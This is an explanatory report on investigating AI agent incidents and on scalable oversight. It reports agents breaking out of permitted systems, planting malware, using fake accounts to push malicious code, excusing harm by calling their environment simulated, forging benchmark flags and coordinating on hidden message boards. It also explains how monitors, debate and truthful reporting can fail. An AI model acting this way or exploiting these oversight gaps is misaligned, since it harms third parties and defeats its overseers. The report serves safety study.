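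Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics, while the other two changes did not. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with about $320 for a method that estimates each example's influence on training and $500 for having another model judge the examples. These figures don't include the work of building the probe. The other methods did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

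The behaviour became much less common when the data changed, which is strong evidence that the data contributed to it. But more than a third of the harmful responses remained after the researchers removed the 30,000 pairs, so the rest of the data must have contributed too. The method also needs the training data and a version of the model from before the fault appeared, and only the developer of the shop's agent is likely to have both.

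### Anthropic's search for a root cause

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's habit of biased reasoning. If training had rewarded this habit, it should have become more common as training continued. AI classifiers found mild forms of it in 3.4% of early training episodes but only about 2% of later ones.

In about 0.025% of episodes, the behaviour was closer to the PyPI incident, and the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer tasks, some of which had no working solution because of design faults. The surroundings really were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that such training may lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

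Anthropic found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

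Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the copy's score fell from about 5.2 to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the exercises help. It doesn't prove that leaving them out caused the PyPI incident, since the exercises could reduce biased reasoning that had some other cause.

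### Rerunning the incident and fresh variants

The most obvious way to test a fix is to put the corrected system back in the original incident and see what it does. Anthropic placed two newer models at the point just before each original model took harmful action, and sampled one turn. The table shows approximately how often each model did not proceed.

| Model | Mythos 5's run | Internal research model's run | Opus 4.7's run |
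|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The internal research model's run shows that Opus 5 still had the problem, though it would have looked completely fixed if Anthropic had tested only the Mythos 5 incident. These results are limited because the newer models had to continue from another model's actions, and a single turn can't show what they would have done next.

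Anthropic therefore also built new versions of the situation. On a simulated internet, an AI auditor gave each model a hacking exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them, such as planting malicious software or breaking into another organisation's system. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Both were a large improvement on Mythos 5, but neither was better than the older Opus 4.7, which had a rate of 22%.

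The rates are hard to interpret. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them. Whenever the newer models did serious harm, they had also said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might make the same excuse there, as Mythos 5 did.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how misleading a single scenario can be. Anthropic recreated a simplified form of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried out the attack, including Mythos 5, which did worst in the hacking exercise. A developer who used only this test would have approved that model. The test did catch a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring, which attacked in 38% of runs.

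A fix can also have side effects that no incident would reveal. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes a way to find them by exaggerating the difference between the models before and after a change. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the method adjusts it:

amplified score = new score + *α* × (new score − old score)

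If a harmful word's score rises from −6 to −5 after retraining and *α* is 3, the amplified score is −2, which makes the word about 20 times more likely relative to a word whose score did not change. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification, the rate rose to about once in 30.

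The amplified rate doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, and a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested related methods on 56 models with hidden behaviours. One method worked well on models that had learned the behaviour from artificial documents, but did little better than the baseline on those that had learned it from example conversations.

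The main danger in testing a fix is that the system will pass the known incident while the fault behind it remains. If the shop told its agent to ignore any note about 60 days, a replay of the grinder request might give the right result, but a note saying "two months" or "45 days" could still mislead the agent. The shop should test such notes, along with missing and badly formatted delivery dates, other products, and customers who ask on day 30 or day 31. Before starting work on the fix, the engineer should also set aside some of the real bad refunds and use them only for the final test. If she keeps adjusting the instructions until those refunds pass too, she will need new cases for that test.

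## Testing whether inspection and rollback work

The shop can now log decisions, search them, replay them and charge money back, but it has tried these methods only on the fault the clerk happened to notice. A drill would show how well they work on other faults before a real one does more damage.

### A drill with planted faults

Suppose an engineer sets up a copy of the shop with test bank accounts and runs 2,000 invented refund requests through it over five days. She plants four faults, each of which makes the agent treat ten customers wrongly, and doesn't tell the reviewers what the faults are.

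| Planted fault | Bad decisions found | Time from the first bad decision to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| False note in memory | 10 of 10 | 2 hours |
| Missing delivery dates | 10 of 10 | 6 hours |
| Refunds paid twice after a restart | 8 of 10 | 48 hours |
| Valid claims refused when the customer's English is poor | 0 of 10 | Not found |

The *detection rate* is the share of planted bad decisions that the reviewers found, here 28 of 40, or 70%. It depends heavily on what the engineer planted, and would have been 100% with only the first two faults. The ten decisions that followed from the memory note also aren't really separate tests, because one search returns them all. Next time, the engineer should plant more kinds of fault rather than more examples of each. She should also count false alarms, since reviewers who flagged every decision would have a perfect detection rate.

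*Time to detection* is the time from the first bad decision until somebody recognises the fault. The median for the three faults that the reviewers found is 6 hours, but leaving out the fourth, which they missed, makes detection look faster than it was. Counting the fourth as longer than five days raises the median to 27 hours, halfway between 6 and 48. The real agent would decide about 66,000 requests in 48 hours.

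The shop should agree beforehand when the clock starts and stops. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack reached its height between 11 and 13 July, that an internal alert went off on 19 July, and that OpenAI identified its own agents as the source on 20 July. Identification took nine days counted from 11 July, but 24 days counted from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had already opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' traffic caused an outage. At that point it had not discovered everything the agents were doing.

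A short response time can also be misleading. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents when they targeted real people on the internet. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour, according to its *Incident Report*, but that hour is measured from when staff discovered the activity, not from when the agents started it.

The *share of actions recorded* is the percentage of actions in an outside record that also appear in the log. In the drill, the test bank lists 1,250 payments, and 1,235 of them (98.8%) have a log entry. All 15 missing payments went through a backup server, so a fault confined to that server would not show up in the log.

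For the *share of effects reversed*, the engineer should again rely on the bank. The shop's software reports that all 28 chargebacks succeeded, but the money came back in only 25 cases. The shop therefore put things right for this share of the customers it had wronged:

28/40 × 25/28 = 25/40 = 62.5%

The first fraction is the detection rate and the second is the success rate of the chargebacks. Even if every chargeback had succeeded, the result would have risen only to 70%, so this shop should first work on finding more faults.

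*Time to restore* runs from the decision to restore the system until it works properly again. The engineer starts a restore at 14:00, and at 14:20 the software reports that it has finished. But the restored copy contains an expired password for the courier's tracking service, so the agent can't look up delivery dates. She fixes this, and the test requests pass at 16:30. The time to restore is two and a half hours, not 20 minutes, and the real shop would have received about 3,450 requests in that time.

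### Why an undo path can fail

In the three failed chargebacks, the bank accepted the request but later rejected it because the customer had closed the account. The shop's software had counted each request as completed once the bank accepted it.

Other faults stay hidden until somebody needs to undo something. A bank may refuse chargebacks after a time limit. A new version of the shop's software may be unable to read an old backup. The undo may cover only one way of taking an action, as at Railway, where the dashboard delayed deletions but the programming interface did not. It may also depend on the thing that failed, as when PocketOS kept backups beside the database they were meant to protect.

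The shop should therefore test each undo path in the drill on both old and recent actions. Charging back a payment made ten minutes ago is a poor test of whether the shop can charge back one made two months ago. The engineer should also place some ordinary orders after the checkpoint and check that the restore keeps them. A restore that removed them would be fast and complete, but it would harm customers whose orders were valid.

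### Old decisions and second investigators

Replays need regular testing too. The shop could keep a fixed set of old decisions and resample them every month. In October, the agent repeated the grinder refund in 62 of 100 resamples. If it repeated the refund in only 35 of 100 resamples of the same record in December, the drop would be 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The developer might have changed the model without changing its version number, or the replay software might be sending the model different input. Until the shop knew the cause, new replays would be weak evidence about why the agent made its decisions in October.

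Drills measure how many planted faults the reviewers miss. To estimate how many real ones they miss, the shop can have two people review the same decisions without seeing each other's results. If the first finds *A* bad decisions, the second finds *B*, and *C* appear on both lists, an estimate of the total is:

total ≈ *A* × *B* / *C*

Suppose two reviewers in the drill find 24 and 20 bad decisions, with 16 in common. Together they have found 28, and the formula estimates a total of 30, but the true total is 40. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the reviewers miss things independently, and both of them missed every unfair refusal. Two reviewers with different methods, such as one who searches transcripts and one who compares refusal rates between groups of customers, would be less likely to miss the same decisions.

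AISI and Anthropic both investigated a real incident in AISI's testing. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

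In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how AISI rebuilt the challenge in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic, which carried out its own analysis, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

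That disagreement is useful, because a single report might have presented either explanation as settled. Both investigators also had something at stake, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. The findings they agree on are more convincing than they would be from either investigator alone, though both studied the same incident and any gaps in its records could have affected both investigations.

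### What METR asked for and what OpenAI allowed

An outside investigator can find only what the company lets it examine. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR described the access a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that access with what METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI.

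| | METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI |
| Staff | Interviews | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data and, ideally, retrain without parts of it | Outside the agreed questions |

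METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

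OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms. OpenAI limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

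Critics called the investigation too small and too narrow. The agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the chosen dates left out some of the most serious activity. The investigators did not have the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not use replays to test why it had joined in. Some critics also refuse to call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same investigators next time. They would prefer investigations that a company cannot decline, like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

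METR took no payment apart from the free model credits. It says it accepted the terms because it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit and invited them back after they identified gaps.

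These are good reasons for accepting the offer, since the alternative was probably OpenAI's account alone. But an investigator who worries about being invited back still has a reason to be gentle, which is the critics' main point, and METR admits to feeling that pressure. Nobody asked METR to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether the cause has gone, so its report is good evidence only of what the agents did in those few days in July.

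### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, which both organizations could agree to extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. Preparing for the investigation had already led Anthropic to discover the fourth break-in.

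METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. A list of updates from METR contained no report on these incidents as of 23 November. This is weak evidence, because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report, which METR published in August.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

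A developer's right to redact an outside review can matter more than a right to block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the review altogether, but Anthropic removed nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was based on much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

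Deeper access therefore produced a better-informed judgement that readers are less able to check. METR partly makes up for this by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every such agreement should allow at least a list like this, so that readers know when something is missing and can decide how far to trust the rest.

### Duties to report incidents

Companies chose to allow all of this access. The law requires some of them to report incidents, but they can do that without opening their records.

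California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They are mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify, since nobody was hurt and the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer.

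New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's law gives outside investigators the right to read transcripts or run the model.

The EU has stronger powers. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand documents, obtain access to these models to evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026.

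For high-risk systems, Article 73 generally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter limits for the worst cases. Until it has told the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Article 21 also lets authorities request the system's logs. The postponed rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

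Of the three, only the EU expressly compels access to models and records, and only for public authorities and the experts they appoint. That power may not cover every incident, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI, for example, described the main model in the Hugging Face attack as a research model that it did not intend to release.

None of these duties is likely to cover an £85 refund. If the shop wants its developer to keep the old model, replay decisions on it and let an outsider check the results, it will have to put that in the contract before anything goes wrong.

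## Reviewing a system more capable than its reviewers

A clerk can judge a refund in five minutes because the rule is simple and the evidence fits on a page. Suppose the shop puts a more capable agent in charge of purchasing. It forecasts demand for 6,000 products, negotiates with suppliers and places orders, all better than anyone on the staff. The log is as complete as before, but a clerk who reads the record of a July order for 4,000 heaters may have no idea whether it was a good decision.

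Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says the aim is to design "protocols that enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system".

### Four gaps

Reviewers can fall behind a system in volume, speed, expertise or access to its reasoning. More time and computing power can narrow some of these gaps much more than others.

| Gap | At the shop | What more time or computing can do |
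|---|---|---|
| Volume | The agent places more orders than staff can read | Close most of it |
| Speed | The goods leave the supplier before anyone looks | Close it for the record, but not for the goods |
| Expertise | Staff read an order and can't tell whether it was wise | Close part of it |
| Hidden reasoning | The log doesn't contain the real reasons for an order | Very little, without access to the model |

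Whether a large volume of transcripts can be reviewed depends mostly on money. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which no team of people could have read. Claude had a fairly simple question to answer, whereas METR's investigators wanted to know why agents had acted as they did. Their AI analysts, which were often unreliable, used about $300 of computing per transcript. At that rate, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would cost nearly $2.8 billion.

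A reviewer's speed matters less after the fact, because the record doesn't change while they read it. Wijk and colleagues report that in the Hugging Face attack, more than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. Nobody could have followed that as it happened, but the messages were still there in August. Delaying the review does harm only where the effects are still spreading.

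Reviewers can close some gaps in expertise by spending more time. Wijk and colleagues kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" on the board and first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' large projects. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name. More time won't help a clerk whose agent based its forecast on a faint pattern across 6,000 products. She could ask another AI system to explain the pattern, but then she would have to judge that system's explanation.

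If the agent's reasons aren't in the transcript, reading it more slowly won't recover them. Replaying the decision or reading the model's activations may recover some, but both require access to the model.

The shop could easily spend money on the wrong problem. Doubling its reviewing staff would let it check twice as many purchases, but it would still judge each one as badly as before.

### What hindsight adds

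The first argument for reviewing decisions afterwards is that the reviewer can see their outcomes. By December, the reviewer knows how many heaters the shop sold, which the agent could not have known in July, and counting the unsold ones takes no skill at forecasting.

One good result could be luck, so outcomes are better evidence about an agent's general judgement than about a single order. Suppose a careless buyer would choose correctly half the time and the agent does so 60% of the time. The shop would need the results of nearly 200 decisions for an 80% chance of telling the agent from the careless buyer. A purchasing agent makes that many in a day, though the shop may have to wait a season for the results.

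A reviewer can also break a decision into parts and check each one. Someone who could not have written the purchasing plan can still check whether the supplier quoted £11 a unit and whether the warehouse had room. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, as with a crossword.

Replays would also let an engineer measure how much the supplier's sales pitch affected the order, even if she didn't understand the forecast.

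AI assistance can improve a reviewer's judgement even when the assistant makes mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. The result is encouraging but old, and neither the people nor the chatbot was much more capable than the other.

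Real decisions also have an advantage over tests. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes simulations in which three older Claude models worked as research assistants at an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. None did, but when AISI asked them to tell these tests from ordinary work, they could do so reliably, so their good behaviour might not carry over to real work. The models recognised the tests by their subject rather than their setting, which was realistic enough that they could not reliably tell when a real task was run inside the simulation. A log of past purchases avoids much of this problem because the agent made those decisions during real work.

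### Harm that hindsight misses

All of this assumes that a harmful decision eventually looks harmful to somebody. Suppose the agent switches to a cheaper supplier of battery packs. The packs pass their safety tests, customers don't complain, and reviewers in December credit the agent with saving £40,000. In the third year the packs begin to swell and catch fire, and by then the harm can't be undone. The December review was accurate on the evidence available, but it would have encouraged the shop to let the agent make more decisions of the same kind.

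Reviewing a decision in parts can also hide harm. Forty contracts might each be the best available, and a clerk might approve all forty, even though all the suppliers depend on the same factory. To find this danger, a reviewer has to think of checking the contracts together.

AI reviewers don't solve this if they share the system's faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad decisions. If their mistakes were unrelated, three reviewers would all miss only 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses came from a shared blind spot, all three would still miss about 5%, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly change that. METR's analysts and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's story about a simulation had this kind of blind spot in common.

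Much of the evidence on AI reviewers also comes from strong models reviewing weaker ones. Canale and Soulis deliberately collected failures from small models, so most of the models that diagnosed them were probably more capable than the agents they reviewed. Even the best reviewer repaired only about half the failures.

The case for hindsight is convincing for frequent decisions with quick, measurable results, such as most of the agent's orders, but weak for rare decisions with large, slow effects. A shop might choose its main battery supplier once every five years, so it will never have 200 results to compare.

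### Eliciting latent knowledge

When reviewers question an agent that knows more than they do, it might give the answer they would have come up with themselves.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Other software uses its predictions to choose actions whose results look good to people. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that never appears on camera, and Christiano and colleagues want a way to extract it.

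Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera so that the footage looks the same. People would like to train a *reporter*, an addition to the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want a *direct translator*, which answers from the model's own information, but they might get a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person watching the footage would believe.

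| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen, camera hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | Diamond in place | Diamond in place |
| Direct translator's answer | Yes | No |
| Human simulator's answer | Yes | Yes |

Training can't easily separate a reporter that tells the truth from one that tells people what they believe is true. People can label correctly only the cases they understand, and on those cases both reporters give the same answers. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training then doesn't favor the truthful reporter over the other.

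Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes, and a hacked camera fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 980. Training that rewards agreement with the labels will favour the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that nobody knows how to do direct translation, and warns that a search for any mapping from the model's picture of the world to a person's may produce the human simulator. One group of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. A human simulator can't distinguish two worlds with identical footage, so it would earn less reward. But a reporter could also give different answers in the two worlds for some irrelevant reason, so somebody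 would still have to know which answer was true.

If the shop's staff ask the purchasing agent whether the battery packs are safe, an agent trained on staff approval may reply that they passed every test, which is what the staff would conclude from the certificates. Its activations might link the supplier's new factory with early failures. The reply would be true, so checking each sentence wouldn't reveal the omission. Reading the activations is an attempt to translate what the model knows directly, but current tools sometimes describe the surrounding text instead.

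### Debate

Another approach is *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge only has to follow the point on which the two sides finally disagree, not the whole argument.

Suppose the purchasing agent defends an order with a calculation of a million steps. A second system claims that the later half contains an error. The two systems keep halving the disputed part until, after 20 rounds, a single step remains (2²⁰ is about a million). That step is perhaps a multiplication, which a clerk can check with a calculator.

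Debate works only if the honest debater can find the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The honest debater can run a test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and the judge can't follow it.

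The dishonest debater then splits the claim in two: that there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and that there is none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which. Reaching the factor would take about 1,000 correct guesses in a row. The debate will almost certainly end on a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater. An honest critic of a forecast built on 10,000 assumptions could lose in much the same way.

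*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who worked out when this kind of debate remains sound despite obfuscated arguments. In their *prover-estimator debate*, the prover breaks a claim into parts and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true, without having to find the flaw. In the example, the estimator would give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor. To win, the prover has to show that one of those figures is too high or too low, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the factor is either.

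Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Some true claims have no stable argument. Suppose a plan is safe only if all of its 1,000 parts are sound, and they are. If the estimator gives each part a 99.9% chance of being sound instead of 100%, each estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated chance that all the parts are sound falls to 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). An order supported by several independent signs of demand would be much easier to defend. The proof doesn't show how many important decisions have stable arguments, which remains an open question.

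### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how success depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play four games, each between a *Guard*, which tries to maintain oversight, and a *Houdini*, which tries to defeat it. From the results, they gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

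P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *G* is the Guard's rating in that game and *H* is the Houdini's. The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to rise in a straight line with its general ability, between a level where it can't play at all and one where it can't improve further. The last column below gives their estimate of the chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

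| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden enemy | Both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | The Guard | 9.4% |

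Debate did by far the best, but its 51.7% is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by choosing between the two sides at random.

These estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the final system is 500 points above the first overseer, and the game favours Guards by 200 points.

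| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are easier, but they all have to succeed. Two steps are best here, and they raise the chance only slightly.

The figures are a poor guide to how often a real review would succeed. The games were simple, the players were models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in Wargames another model decided what happened. Engels and colleagues also point out that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiment didn't allow for.

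Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to reviewing past decisions, because the Guard inspects a finished program. Stronger Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their programs worked. Working backdoors from more capable models were no harder to spot, at least at the level of ability tested. The Guards had none of a reviewer's usual advantages, such as knowing the outcomes or being able to run the other model again.

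More recent work has mostly looked at other parts of the problem. Canale and Soulis report that Overman and Bayati (2026) showed weaker overseers can constrain a stronger misaligned agent while it works on a modified set of programming tasks. Canale and Soulis also found that a model good at explaining failures could be poor at preventing them. Success at one kind of oversight therefore doesn't establish success at another, and the 2025 figures remain a rough guide to something nobody has measured directly.

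### Certificates that a weaker checker can verify

In some cases the gap in ability doesn't matter. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check by multiplying them. The two numbers are a *certificate*, which is evidence a reviewer can verify with a simple procedure, however clever its author was.

Machine-checkable proofs also let a reviewer check difficult mathematics and software. The author writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that it follows from the steps before it. The program doesn't need to understand the proof or be able to find one. The reviewer has to trust the program and read the statement of the theorem, but doesn't have to read the thousands of lines of proof.

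The shop could require a certificate before each refund. The agent would supply the order number, delivery date and request date, and ordinary code would check them against the shop's records and the 30-day limit. For the coffee grinder, the code would find that 47 days had passed between delivery and the request, and block the refund. This check would work just as well if the agent were far more capable.

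But a certificate covers only the conditions in its rule. If the courier had recorded the wrong delivery date, the code would accept it. ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face incident, had a more serious gap. An agent was supposed to break into a program and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that served as proof of the break-in. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce them without breaking into anything. They didn't use this method, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the forged flags would have passed.

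Most decisions have no formal specification. Nobody can define a trustworthy supplier, or a fair exception for a bereaved customer, in terms a program could check. The shop can still certify parts of these decisions, such as the arithmetic and the spending limit, which leaves its reviewers more time for the rest.

### When models write less of their reasoning

The method for explaining a past decision relies heavily on chains of thought, and Lindsey's account of Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that these are becoming less useful.

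Reasoning can also be hard to understand even when reviewers can see all of it. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' full chains of thought, but they weren't sure what some phrases meant and marked these in their report. The agents' messages to each other were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that mixed names, file versions and requests. These messages were apparently enough for the agents to coordinate hundreds of participants.

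The loss would mainly make it harder to search for explanations. Suppose a decision depended on 40 pieces of information. If the agent's reasoning pointed to two of them, an engineer could test all four combinations with 400 replays, as she did for the grinder. Without that lead, testing every piece at 200 replays each would take 8,000 replays, and testing every pair would take 156,000. More computing power could make this feasible when the runs are short, but she would still miss any possible cause that she hadn't thought to vary.

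She would also lose evidence about what the agent knew. A transcript containing "Delivered 47 days ago, so outside the 30-day window" shows at least that the agent had compared the dates correctly. With only the payment request, she couldn't tell whether the agent knew the delivery was outside the window or had misread the dates.

Chains of thought were never complete, and they misled Anthropic about its own incidents. But investigators can test even a misleading chain of thought, and activation readings aren't yet reliable enough to replace it.

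### Limited capability as the main safeguard

In October 2026, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports this claim by arguing that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is useful for checking errors but can hardly count as an independent opinion on Claude.

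Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

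This review was fairly brief and based on one document, but its reasoning matters more than its verdict. If a system is safe because it couldn't do catastrophic harm, its reviewers can miss things without catastrophic results. That protection weakens as the system improves, and its decisions also become harder to review. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

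Limits on AI capability may already provide a less comfortable safety margin. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, this time after seeing extensive private data. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.
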